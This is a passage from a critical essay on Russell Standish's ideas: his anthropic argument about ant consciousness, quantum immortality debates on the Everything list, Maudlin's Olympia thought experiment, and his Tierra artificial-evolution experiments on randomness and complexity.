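Standish took S(m) from a study of grassland insects that Siemann and colleagues published in 1999. They found that the number of species in a size class varied roughly as the square root of the number of individuals, so S(m) ∝ P(m)^(1/2). Substituting this into the first formula and solving for P(m) gives

P(m) ∝ m^(−3/2).

If the smallest conscious animal has mass m₀, the share of conscious animals heavier than 10 kg is (10 kg/m₀)^(−1/2). If the smallest are nematodes, tiny worms weighing about a millionth of a gram, the mass ratio is 10^10 and the share is 10^−5. If the smallest are ants, the share is about 10^−4. If only mammals are conscious, starting with a 2-gram pygmy shrew, it is about 1.4%.

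The result depends heavily on the square root. Changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the share for nematodes from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 300, and changing it to 0.6 would lower the share to about two in a billion. Standish acknowledged that the study covered only insects and left out the huge diversity of nematodes, but he extended it over ten orders of magnitude of body mass, so his precise figures are unreliable. The broad conclusion is safer, because humans are also a tiny minority in a simple count of ants and humans.

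### The confidence formula

Let A be the hypothesis that all animals are conscious, and B the observation that your mass exceeds 10 kg. Standish uses Bayes' theorem:

p(A|B) = p(B|A) × p(A) / p(B).

He sets p(A) to 1 "for the sake of argument", since a lower value would make A less likely still. He cannot calculate p(B), because he doesn't know which animals are conscious, so he borrows an argument from the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If you are a random conscious being, you can be 95% confident that you are not among the heaviest 5%. More generally, with confidence c, the share of conscious beings above 10 kg is more than 1 − c. Standish puts 1 − c in place of p(B) and also treats it as the probability that A is true. This gives (1 − c)² = p(B|A), and therefore

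c = 1 − √p(B|A).

Standish is 99.7% confident that A is false if it includes nematodes, and 99% confident if it extends only to ants. He is only about 90% confident that the claim that all mammals are conscious is false, and he treats that result as inconclusive.

This is not a valid use of Bayes' theorem. If p(A) is 1, we are already certain of A, and no evidence can change that. Then p(B) would have to equal p(B|A), which is 10^−5 for nematodes, but Standish estimates it separately as more than 1 − c. He also uses your body mass twice, first to infer that heavy bodies are reasonably common among conscious beings and then to reject A because A would make them rare.

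A valid calculation needs a rival hypothesis. Suppose the rival is that only large animals are conscious, and that half of them weigh more than 10 kg. Your mass then favours the rival by 50,000 to 1 over the hypothesis that all animals, down to nematodes, are conscious. The mistake therefore made Standish's case look weaker than his assumptions allow. But the corrected calculation also favours the rival by about 35 to 1 over the claim that all mammals are conscious. Standish thought his method gave no definite result for mammals. Applied correctly, it gives substantial evidence that at least the small ones, such as mice and shrews, are not conscious, which is much harder to believe.

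### Whether you are a random sample

These arguments depend on treating yourself as a random draw from conscious beings. One of Burock's examples has the same structure as the ants argument. God tosses a fair coin and creates one person with a red jacket. If the coin lands tails, God also creates a million people with blue jackets. You see that your jacket is red. The self-sampling assumption makes heads about a million times more likely than tails, while the self-indication assumption leaves the odds even. If red jackets stand for humans and blue ones for ants, heads means that ants are not conscious.

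Burock then replaces the people with balls. If someone picks a ball at random from those that exist and it is red, heads is almost certain, but if someone was always going to hand you the red ball, you learn nothing about the coin from its colour. The answer depends on how the ball was selected, and nothing selected you from the world's animals. Mark Greenberg raised a similar doubt about the Doomsday Argument in *Apocalypse not just now*, in the London Review of Books, noting that standard examples of randomness, such as dice and lotteries, are devices people designed to be random.

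Jason had raised much the same objection on the Everything list. Human experiences exist whether or not ants have any, so he gave the probability of having his own as 1. Standish replied to Jason's thought experiment about aliens who create batches of men and women by saying that we cannot define the reference class arbitrarily, but this doesn't address the point about human experiences. Standish also uses similar reasoning in the paper. His argument implies that we should belong to a rare species, but there were about six billion humans. He explains that, "assuming we're born human", we should expect to live when humans are abundant. If we can take being human as given there, he needs to explain why we can't when we ask about ants.

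The choice of reference class is a separate problem. Standish recognized that the class might include only beings that can understand anthropic arguments, or only those that can introspect. Either restriction would exclude ants even if they felt pain. He therefore said the paper could also be read as an argument about which beings belong in the reference class. That reading is easier to defend, but it does not support the paper's title.

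It is also unclear whether members of the reference class must be conscious. A computer with no experiences could reason that, since it is made of silicon, the laws of nature must allow silicon to form. Standish replied that such a computer only makes marks, which mean nothing until a conscious person interprets them. His reply fits his view of information, but it assumes that reasoning requires consciousness, which is the point in dispute.

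Standish accepted that his conclusion, that ants are not conscious, could count against anthropic reasoning, but only for someone who firmly believes that they are. He found the conclusion plausible because ants' brains are so much simpler than ours.

### What insects and colonies do

In April 2024 a group of scientists signed a declaration that all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, may be conscious, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Scientists call for reexamination of animal consciousness* (2024). The signatories rejected talk of "proof" or "certainty", according to the extract in MetaFilter's *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness*. But they counted learning, planning and problem-solving as evidence of consciousness if conscious processing would be a good explanation of the same behaviour in a mammal.

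A report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, reached a conclusion closer to Standish's without using anthropic reasoning. It compared animals with humans, considered possible requirements for consciousness, and rated mammals, birds and fish as more likely than not to be conscious and insects as unlikely to be. It also called these probabilities "made-up".

Behavioural evidence of this kind cannot outweigh odds of 50,000 to 1, so anyone who accepts Standish's sampling rule should remain confident that most insects are not conscious, even after reading the declaration. Readers who find this unreasonable have to reject the rule.

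Standish's conclusion applies to individual ants, and he allowed that a whole nest might be conscious. If the average nest had 10,000 workers, there would be only a few hundred nests for each person, and the sampling argument against conscious nests would be thousands of times weaker than the one against conscious ants.

In *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, Friedman and Søvik (2019) proposed using ant colonies to compare these theories. Theories that tie consciousness to brain anatomy imply that colonies are not conscious, because a colony is not a brain. But colonies meet many of the other conditions for awareness that humans and honeybees meet. Friedman and Søvik did not take a position on whether colonies are conscious.

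Standish also said that his result has no bearing on our duties to animals. But the 2024 declaration says it is irresponsible to ignore a realistic possibility of consciousness in decisions that affect an animal. Even on Standish's own figures, a 1% chance that he is wrong would apply to quadrillions of ants.

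## Survival in many worlds and whether a machine can be a mind

Standish assumes functionalism without arguing for it. On this view, a mind depends on how its parts are functionally arranged, so a good enough copy has the same mind. Functionalism and the many-worlds interpretation together lead him to claim that, from your own point of view, you never die. He is less sure about computationalism, the stronger view that a conscious being is equivalent to some computer program.

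### Copying a person

In Bruno Marchal's standard example, a machine in Brussels scans a traveller, destroys the original body and sends the data to Washington and Moscow, where other machines each build an identical copy. If functionalism is true, both copies have the traveller's mind and memories. An onlooker can predict everything that will happen, but the traveller can't predict which city they will see on opening the door, because each copy sees only one and nothing in Brussels favours either city. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy.

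If every copy repeats the journey, after ten rounds there will be 1,024 travellers, each with a diary listing ten cities. Most of the lists will look like the results of coin tosses, although no step involves chance.

In *KevinTryon* (2009), an email thread that Standish started, Marchal listed further variations. He holds that the uncertainty remains if one copy is built after a long delay, if the original stays alive in Brussels, or if the copies wake up in simulated cities. None of these changes lets a copy know where it is before it looks.

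Jacques Mallah, another member of the Everything list, denied that the traveller in Brussels is uncertain about anything. In his view, depending on how we define "you", either you will become both copies, or you are only a momentary experience and will become neither. Mallah did accept that a copy who has arrived but not yet opened the door should assign a 50% chance to being in each city. He and Marchal agree about the copy's odds at that point, but they disagree about what the traveller should expect before being copied, which is what the argument for immortality depends on.

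### Quantum immortality

On the many-worlds interpretation, ordinary physical processes copy people. Suppose a quantum event has two equally weighted outcomes, one of which would instantly kill someone. Afterwards, only one branch contains a person who remembers the moment before. By the reasoning of the Brussels case, the person should expect to find themselves in that branch, since they would experience nothing in the other. If the same holds for illness and old age, everyone always experiences some branch in which they survive, an idea known as quantum immortality.

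Standish treats quantum suicide as a thought experiment. He calls trying it selfish and warns readers against it. In the branches where the person dies, everyone who loved them loses them.

The conclusion depends on what list members called the "no cul-de-sac" conjecture, that every conscious state has some chance of continuing. A continuation with a tiny weight is enough, but a single state with no continuation would end the sequence. The conjecture is plausible if almost any arrangement of particles occurs somewhere with some small weight. Nobody has proved it, and it also requires that one of the continuations always counts as the same person.

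List member Jesse Mazer identified a more basic gap in the 2009 thread. A mind may be certain to have a next experience whenever a suitable brain state exists somewhere, or there may be some chance that its experience stops. After a 50% chance of death, anyone who experiences anything will experience having survived. This is equally true if there is only one world, where it gives no comfort. If there are many worlds, a survivor is certain to exist, but it doesn't follow that the person in danger should be certain of becoming that survivor.

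### Absolute and relative sampling

Mallah's best-known objection is that immortal people would spend almost all of their lives at enormous ages. If you were immortal, and your present experience were a random sample from your life, you should expect to be extremely old. You aren't, so you are probably not immortal.

Mallah's objection divided the list over how to sample observer moments, the discrete steps of an observer's experience. The objection depends on the absolute self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if your present moment were drawn from all observer moments, weighted by their measure. Under the relative assumption, you draw only your next moment, from those that could follow your present one. In *Many Pasts?*, Standish (2005) explained that the relative rule uses an absolute measure once, to select the moment of birth. He can therefore sample births for the Doomsday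 Argument without having to expect to be very old.

Marchal also took the relative side, as did list members Stathis Papaioannou and Quentin Anciaux. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1* (2007), Marchal said the relative rule "formally" implies immortality, while the absolute rule does not.

In an example from Papaioannou, two computers run the same simulated person from 5:00 to 5:01, and then one computer continues the simulation until 5:02. Papaioannou thought that someone who sees 5:00 on the clock should be certain of experiencing the second minute, even though only one computer runs it. Mallah considered a person who has not looked at the clock and knows only that it is about 5:01. That person should bet two to one that 5:01 has not yet come. The answers are compatible because Papaioannou was asking what follows a known moment, while Mallah was asking which moment it is now.

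Mazer wanted to keep both rules. He compared observer moments to tanks of water that pump into one another. The amount in a tank gives that moment's absolute probability, and the flows out of it give the relative chances of what comes next. If every tank gains as much water as it loses, the amounts never change. No water disappears, so experience never ends, but most of the water need not be in tanks that represent moments of remembering a very long life. Mazer suggested that people near death might pass through simpler and simpler states and then become someone else, without their old memories. Standish agreed that the two measures can coexist but called the two sampling rules incompatible.

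### Why Standish is not a baby

Standish tried to turn Mallah's objection around. In his book, he argued that if the measure of observer moments falls steadily with age, absolute sampling predicts that we should be very young. He is an adult, so he considered absolute sampling absurd.

The argument resumed in February 2009, after *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) set out the case against immortality at length. Standish called the paper disappointing and repeated that its reasoning implies we should be newborns. Mallah replied that branching does not reduce a person's total measure, because if a life splits into N versions, each has 1/N of the original measure. Only death reduces the total, and most people survive childhood. If 10% of people die between the ages of 4 and 30, being 30 is still 90% as likely as being 4.

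Adulthood also lasts longer than childhood. If everyone lived to exactly 80, only 18 years, or 22.5% of life, would be childhood. In his objection, Standish confused the most likely single age with the most likely stage of life. If probability declines slowly with age, the first year is more likely than any other single year, but most of the probability still falls in adulthood.

Within days, Standish conceded that this objection "may be overegged", because measure may fall slowly enough over the first 80 years to weaken it. He still rejected absolute sampling.

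His position does not need the failed objection. Even an immortal has to be 30 at some point, so under the relative rule a 30-year-old has no reason to be surprised by their age. This answers Mallah's objection to quantum immortality, but it also means that their age is no evidence for whether people live for 80 years or forever, since both allow someone to be 30. The built-in assumption that each moment is followed by another favours immortality, but it is very close to the conclusion, so the relative rule gives no independent reason to believe in quantum immortality.

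### Measure and probability

Mallah's paper traces the belief to a confusion between probability and measure, where measure means the amount of consciousness. A 50% danger halves a person's measure, and the deaths in one branch add no consciousness to another. This loss can go unnoticed because everyone left afterwards is a survivor, so the probability of observing survival is 1.

Mallah compares this with a universe so large that it contains many planets with identical people. If half of these people die, the survivors gain nothing. We would immediately see this as a disaster if the deaths took several minutes, and making them instantaneous would make no difference to the survivors. On this account, a 50% risk of death is just as bad in many worlds as in one.

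He also asks what would follow if the surviving branch did count for as much as the original person. In an ordinary measurement nobody dies and both branches survive, so the amount of consciousness would double. Measuring an electron would then add consciousness to the world, as having a child does.

Standish objected that quantum mechanics does not fix the size of the state after a measurement, and that physicists usually rescale it for convenience. Mallah answered that rescaling has physical meaning only if the other branches vanish. Mallah seems right, because in the many-worlds interpretation all the branches remain and each keeps its share of the total.

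Surviving doesn't provide evidence for many worlds either. Suppose 200 people in a population of ten billion each have a 50% chance of dying. About 100 survive whether there is one world or many, so you are equally likely to find yourself among them either way.

Mallah acknowledges that his general argument against immortality rules out an endless life at undiminished measure, but not a tail of ever rarer survivors. For example, if a person's measure stayed constant until 80 and then halved every year, all the years after 80 would together have as much measure as one earlier year. The person would almost certainly find themselves at a normal age, yet some version of them would live to any given age. Mallah says this is not immortality in any meaningful sense. Under Standish's relative rule, each of those versions is certain to continue. They agree that the tail exists but disagree about whether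 anyone should expect to enter it.

Max Tegmark, who publicized the underlying thought experiment, takes an intermediate position. He accepts that a person would subjectively survive a quantum event that would otherwise cause sudden death, but expects an ageing brain to lose self-awareness gradually. Standish saw this as a description of what quantum immortality might be like. In his view, the theory predicts only that everyone gets a "good innings", which might be followed by senility, uploading to a computer, or rebirth into a different consciousness. But survival through rebirth without memories is hard to distinguish from dying while other people live on.

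Supporters of many worlds still disagree about quantum immortality. According to *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, Sean Carroll, David Papineau and David Wallace think our prospects are the same as in a single world ruled by chance. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) reports that most modern discussions reject the idea, including those by believers in many worlds. But Turchin (2018) argues in *Forever and Again* that the objection from falling measure fails. He bases immortality on a very large universe and a theory of identity that allows for copies, so it would not depend on quantum mechanics.

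### Olympia and Klara

If functionalism allows someone to survive as a copy, the copy might run on a computer. The philosopher Tim Maudlin devised a thought experiment that challenges this idea. Suppose a machine called Klara has a conscious experience when it runs a certain program on a certain input. We record every state Klara passes through and build a much simpler machine, Olympia, that goes through the same states in order, like a music box. Olympia is not running the program, because a different input would not change what it does.

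We can correct this by attaching a copy of Klara to each step, ready to take over if the input differs from the recording. Olympia would then respond correctly to any input, so by the usual definition it is running the program. But when the input matches the recording, none of the Klaras does anything. If we jam the connections to them, Olympia stops running the program, although every moving part moves exactly as before. Computationalism therefore seems to imply that idle machinery can determine whether a machine is conscious.

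Marchal had reached a similar result with his "filmed graph". He imagined a network of light-sensitive switches that computes someone's dream, and a film of the network in action. When a switch breaks, we can project the film onto the network to supply the missing signal. As more switches break, the film eventually supplies every signal and the network computes nothing, yet the pattern of activity stays the same.

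Maudlin concluded that computationalism conflicts with the principle that conscious experience depends on physical activity at the time, and he counted this against computationalism. Marchal kept computationalism and gave up the idea that matter produces minds. He attaches consciousness to computations as abstract mathematical objects, so he has to derive physics from them.

Standish tried to keep both principles by bringing in many worlds. The Klaras are idle in this branch, but they move in some other branches where the input is different, so consciousness could depend on physical activity across all the branches.

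This reply is ingenious, but it makes Olympia's consciousness in this branch depend on machines in branches that can't affect it. Mallah's case against immortality relies on the more natural functionalist view that the amount of consciousness in a branch depends only on that branch. Also, a single computer could in principle simulate all the branches one after another, and someone could build an Olympia to replay that simulation. Its Klaras would be idle again, and Standish would need a further set of worlds in which they move.

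### Randomness, free will and programs

In his book, Standish calls computationalism "strictly false" because he thinks minds need randomness, and a program that follows fixed rules has none. But he accepts that Marchal's version of computationalism provides it. The traveller's diary is random to the traveller, even though a program could carry out all the copying. His objection therefore applies to a mind that is a single program with a single history, and does not rule out machine minds in general.

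Standish wants randomness partly because of free will, which he defines as the ability to act irrationally. An animal that always makes the best choice is easy for rivals to predict and exploit, so evolution can favour some unpredictability. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, anyone who plays a fixed pattern will lose to an opponent who notices it. But choosing at random is the rational strategy in that game, so the example does not show that irrationality is an advantage. A pattern that opponents can't work out would also do as well as true randomness. And a random choice is not obviously freer, because the chooser has no more control over it than over a coin toss.

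The other reason is creativity. Standish regards evolution as the only known mechanical process that creates complexity, and he sees human creativity as evolutionary too. An ordinary program can create only limited complexity. If a program of n bits prints a string, the string's shortest description can't be much longer than n bits, because the program itself is a description. A short program can print a billion digits of π, but they contain very little information to anyone who knows the program. Standish suggested two possible ways around this limit. The program could draw on a truly random source, or its workings could be unreadable to the observer, who then couldn't use it as a shorter description.

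### Evolution in Tierra

Standish looked for this limit in Tierra, where self-copying programs mutate and compete for processor time and memory. He measured their complexity with his own formula, counting two programs as equivalent if they fared the same against the others.

In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish reported a run in which longer programs were not at a disadvantage. The organisms grew by accumulating junk, but their complexity did not increase.

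In *The influence of parsimony and randomness on complexity growth in Tierra* (2006), one of the two things Standish varied was how much processor time longer organisms received. If every organism gets the same amount, the shortest reproduce fastest and organisms evolve to be shorter. If time is fully proportional to length, they grow until one takes up more than half the memory and can no longer copy itself. He tested eleven settings near full proportionality, most of them for ten billion instructions, and complexity peaked when long organisms had a slight disadvantage.

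He also replaced Tierra's pseudorandom number generator with one that draws on unpredictable events in the computer's hardware. The best run used the hardware source and produced an organism nearly twice as complex as the ancestor, but only simple organisms appeared in its later stages. The hardware source seemed to do slightly better overall, though Standish thought the difference was unlikely to be statistically significant. His book describes a comparison of three random sources, which also found no real difference.

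The limit on information probably didn't stop these organisms from becoming more complex. Tierra's ancestor is 80 instructions long, and choosing one of the 32 possible instructions takes 5 bits, so it contains at most 400 bits. An organism less than twice as complex contains under 800 bits, or 100 bytes. The program that runs Tierra is far longer than that, so the limit allowed much more complex organisms even with pseudorandom numbers. The simplicity of their world may have stopped them instead.

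Standish suspected that he should have been measuring the complexity of Tierra's whole ecosystem instead of its individual organisms, but he had no good way to do it. On Earth, there is little clear evidence that individual organisms have become more complex over the past 540 million years, while ecosystems have become much more diverse.

Standish wrote in 2006 that nobody had yet built a creative machine, but that is no longer true in the ordinary sense of "creative". By 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve had found a way to multiply certain 4-by-4 grids of numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. AlphaEvolve uses language models to propose changes to programs and keeps the versions that score best, which fits Standish's view that creativity works by evolution. But language models normally get their randomness from pseudorandom generators, so a creative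 machine doesn't appear to need the true randomness he thought it might.
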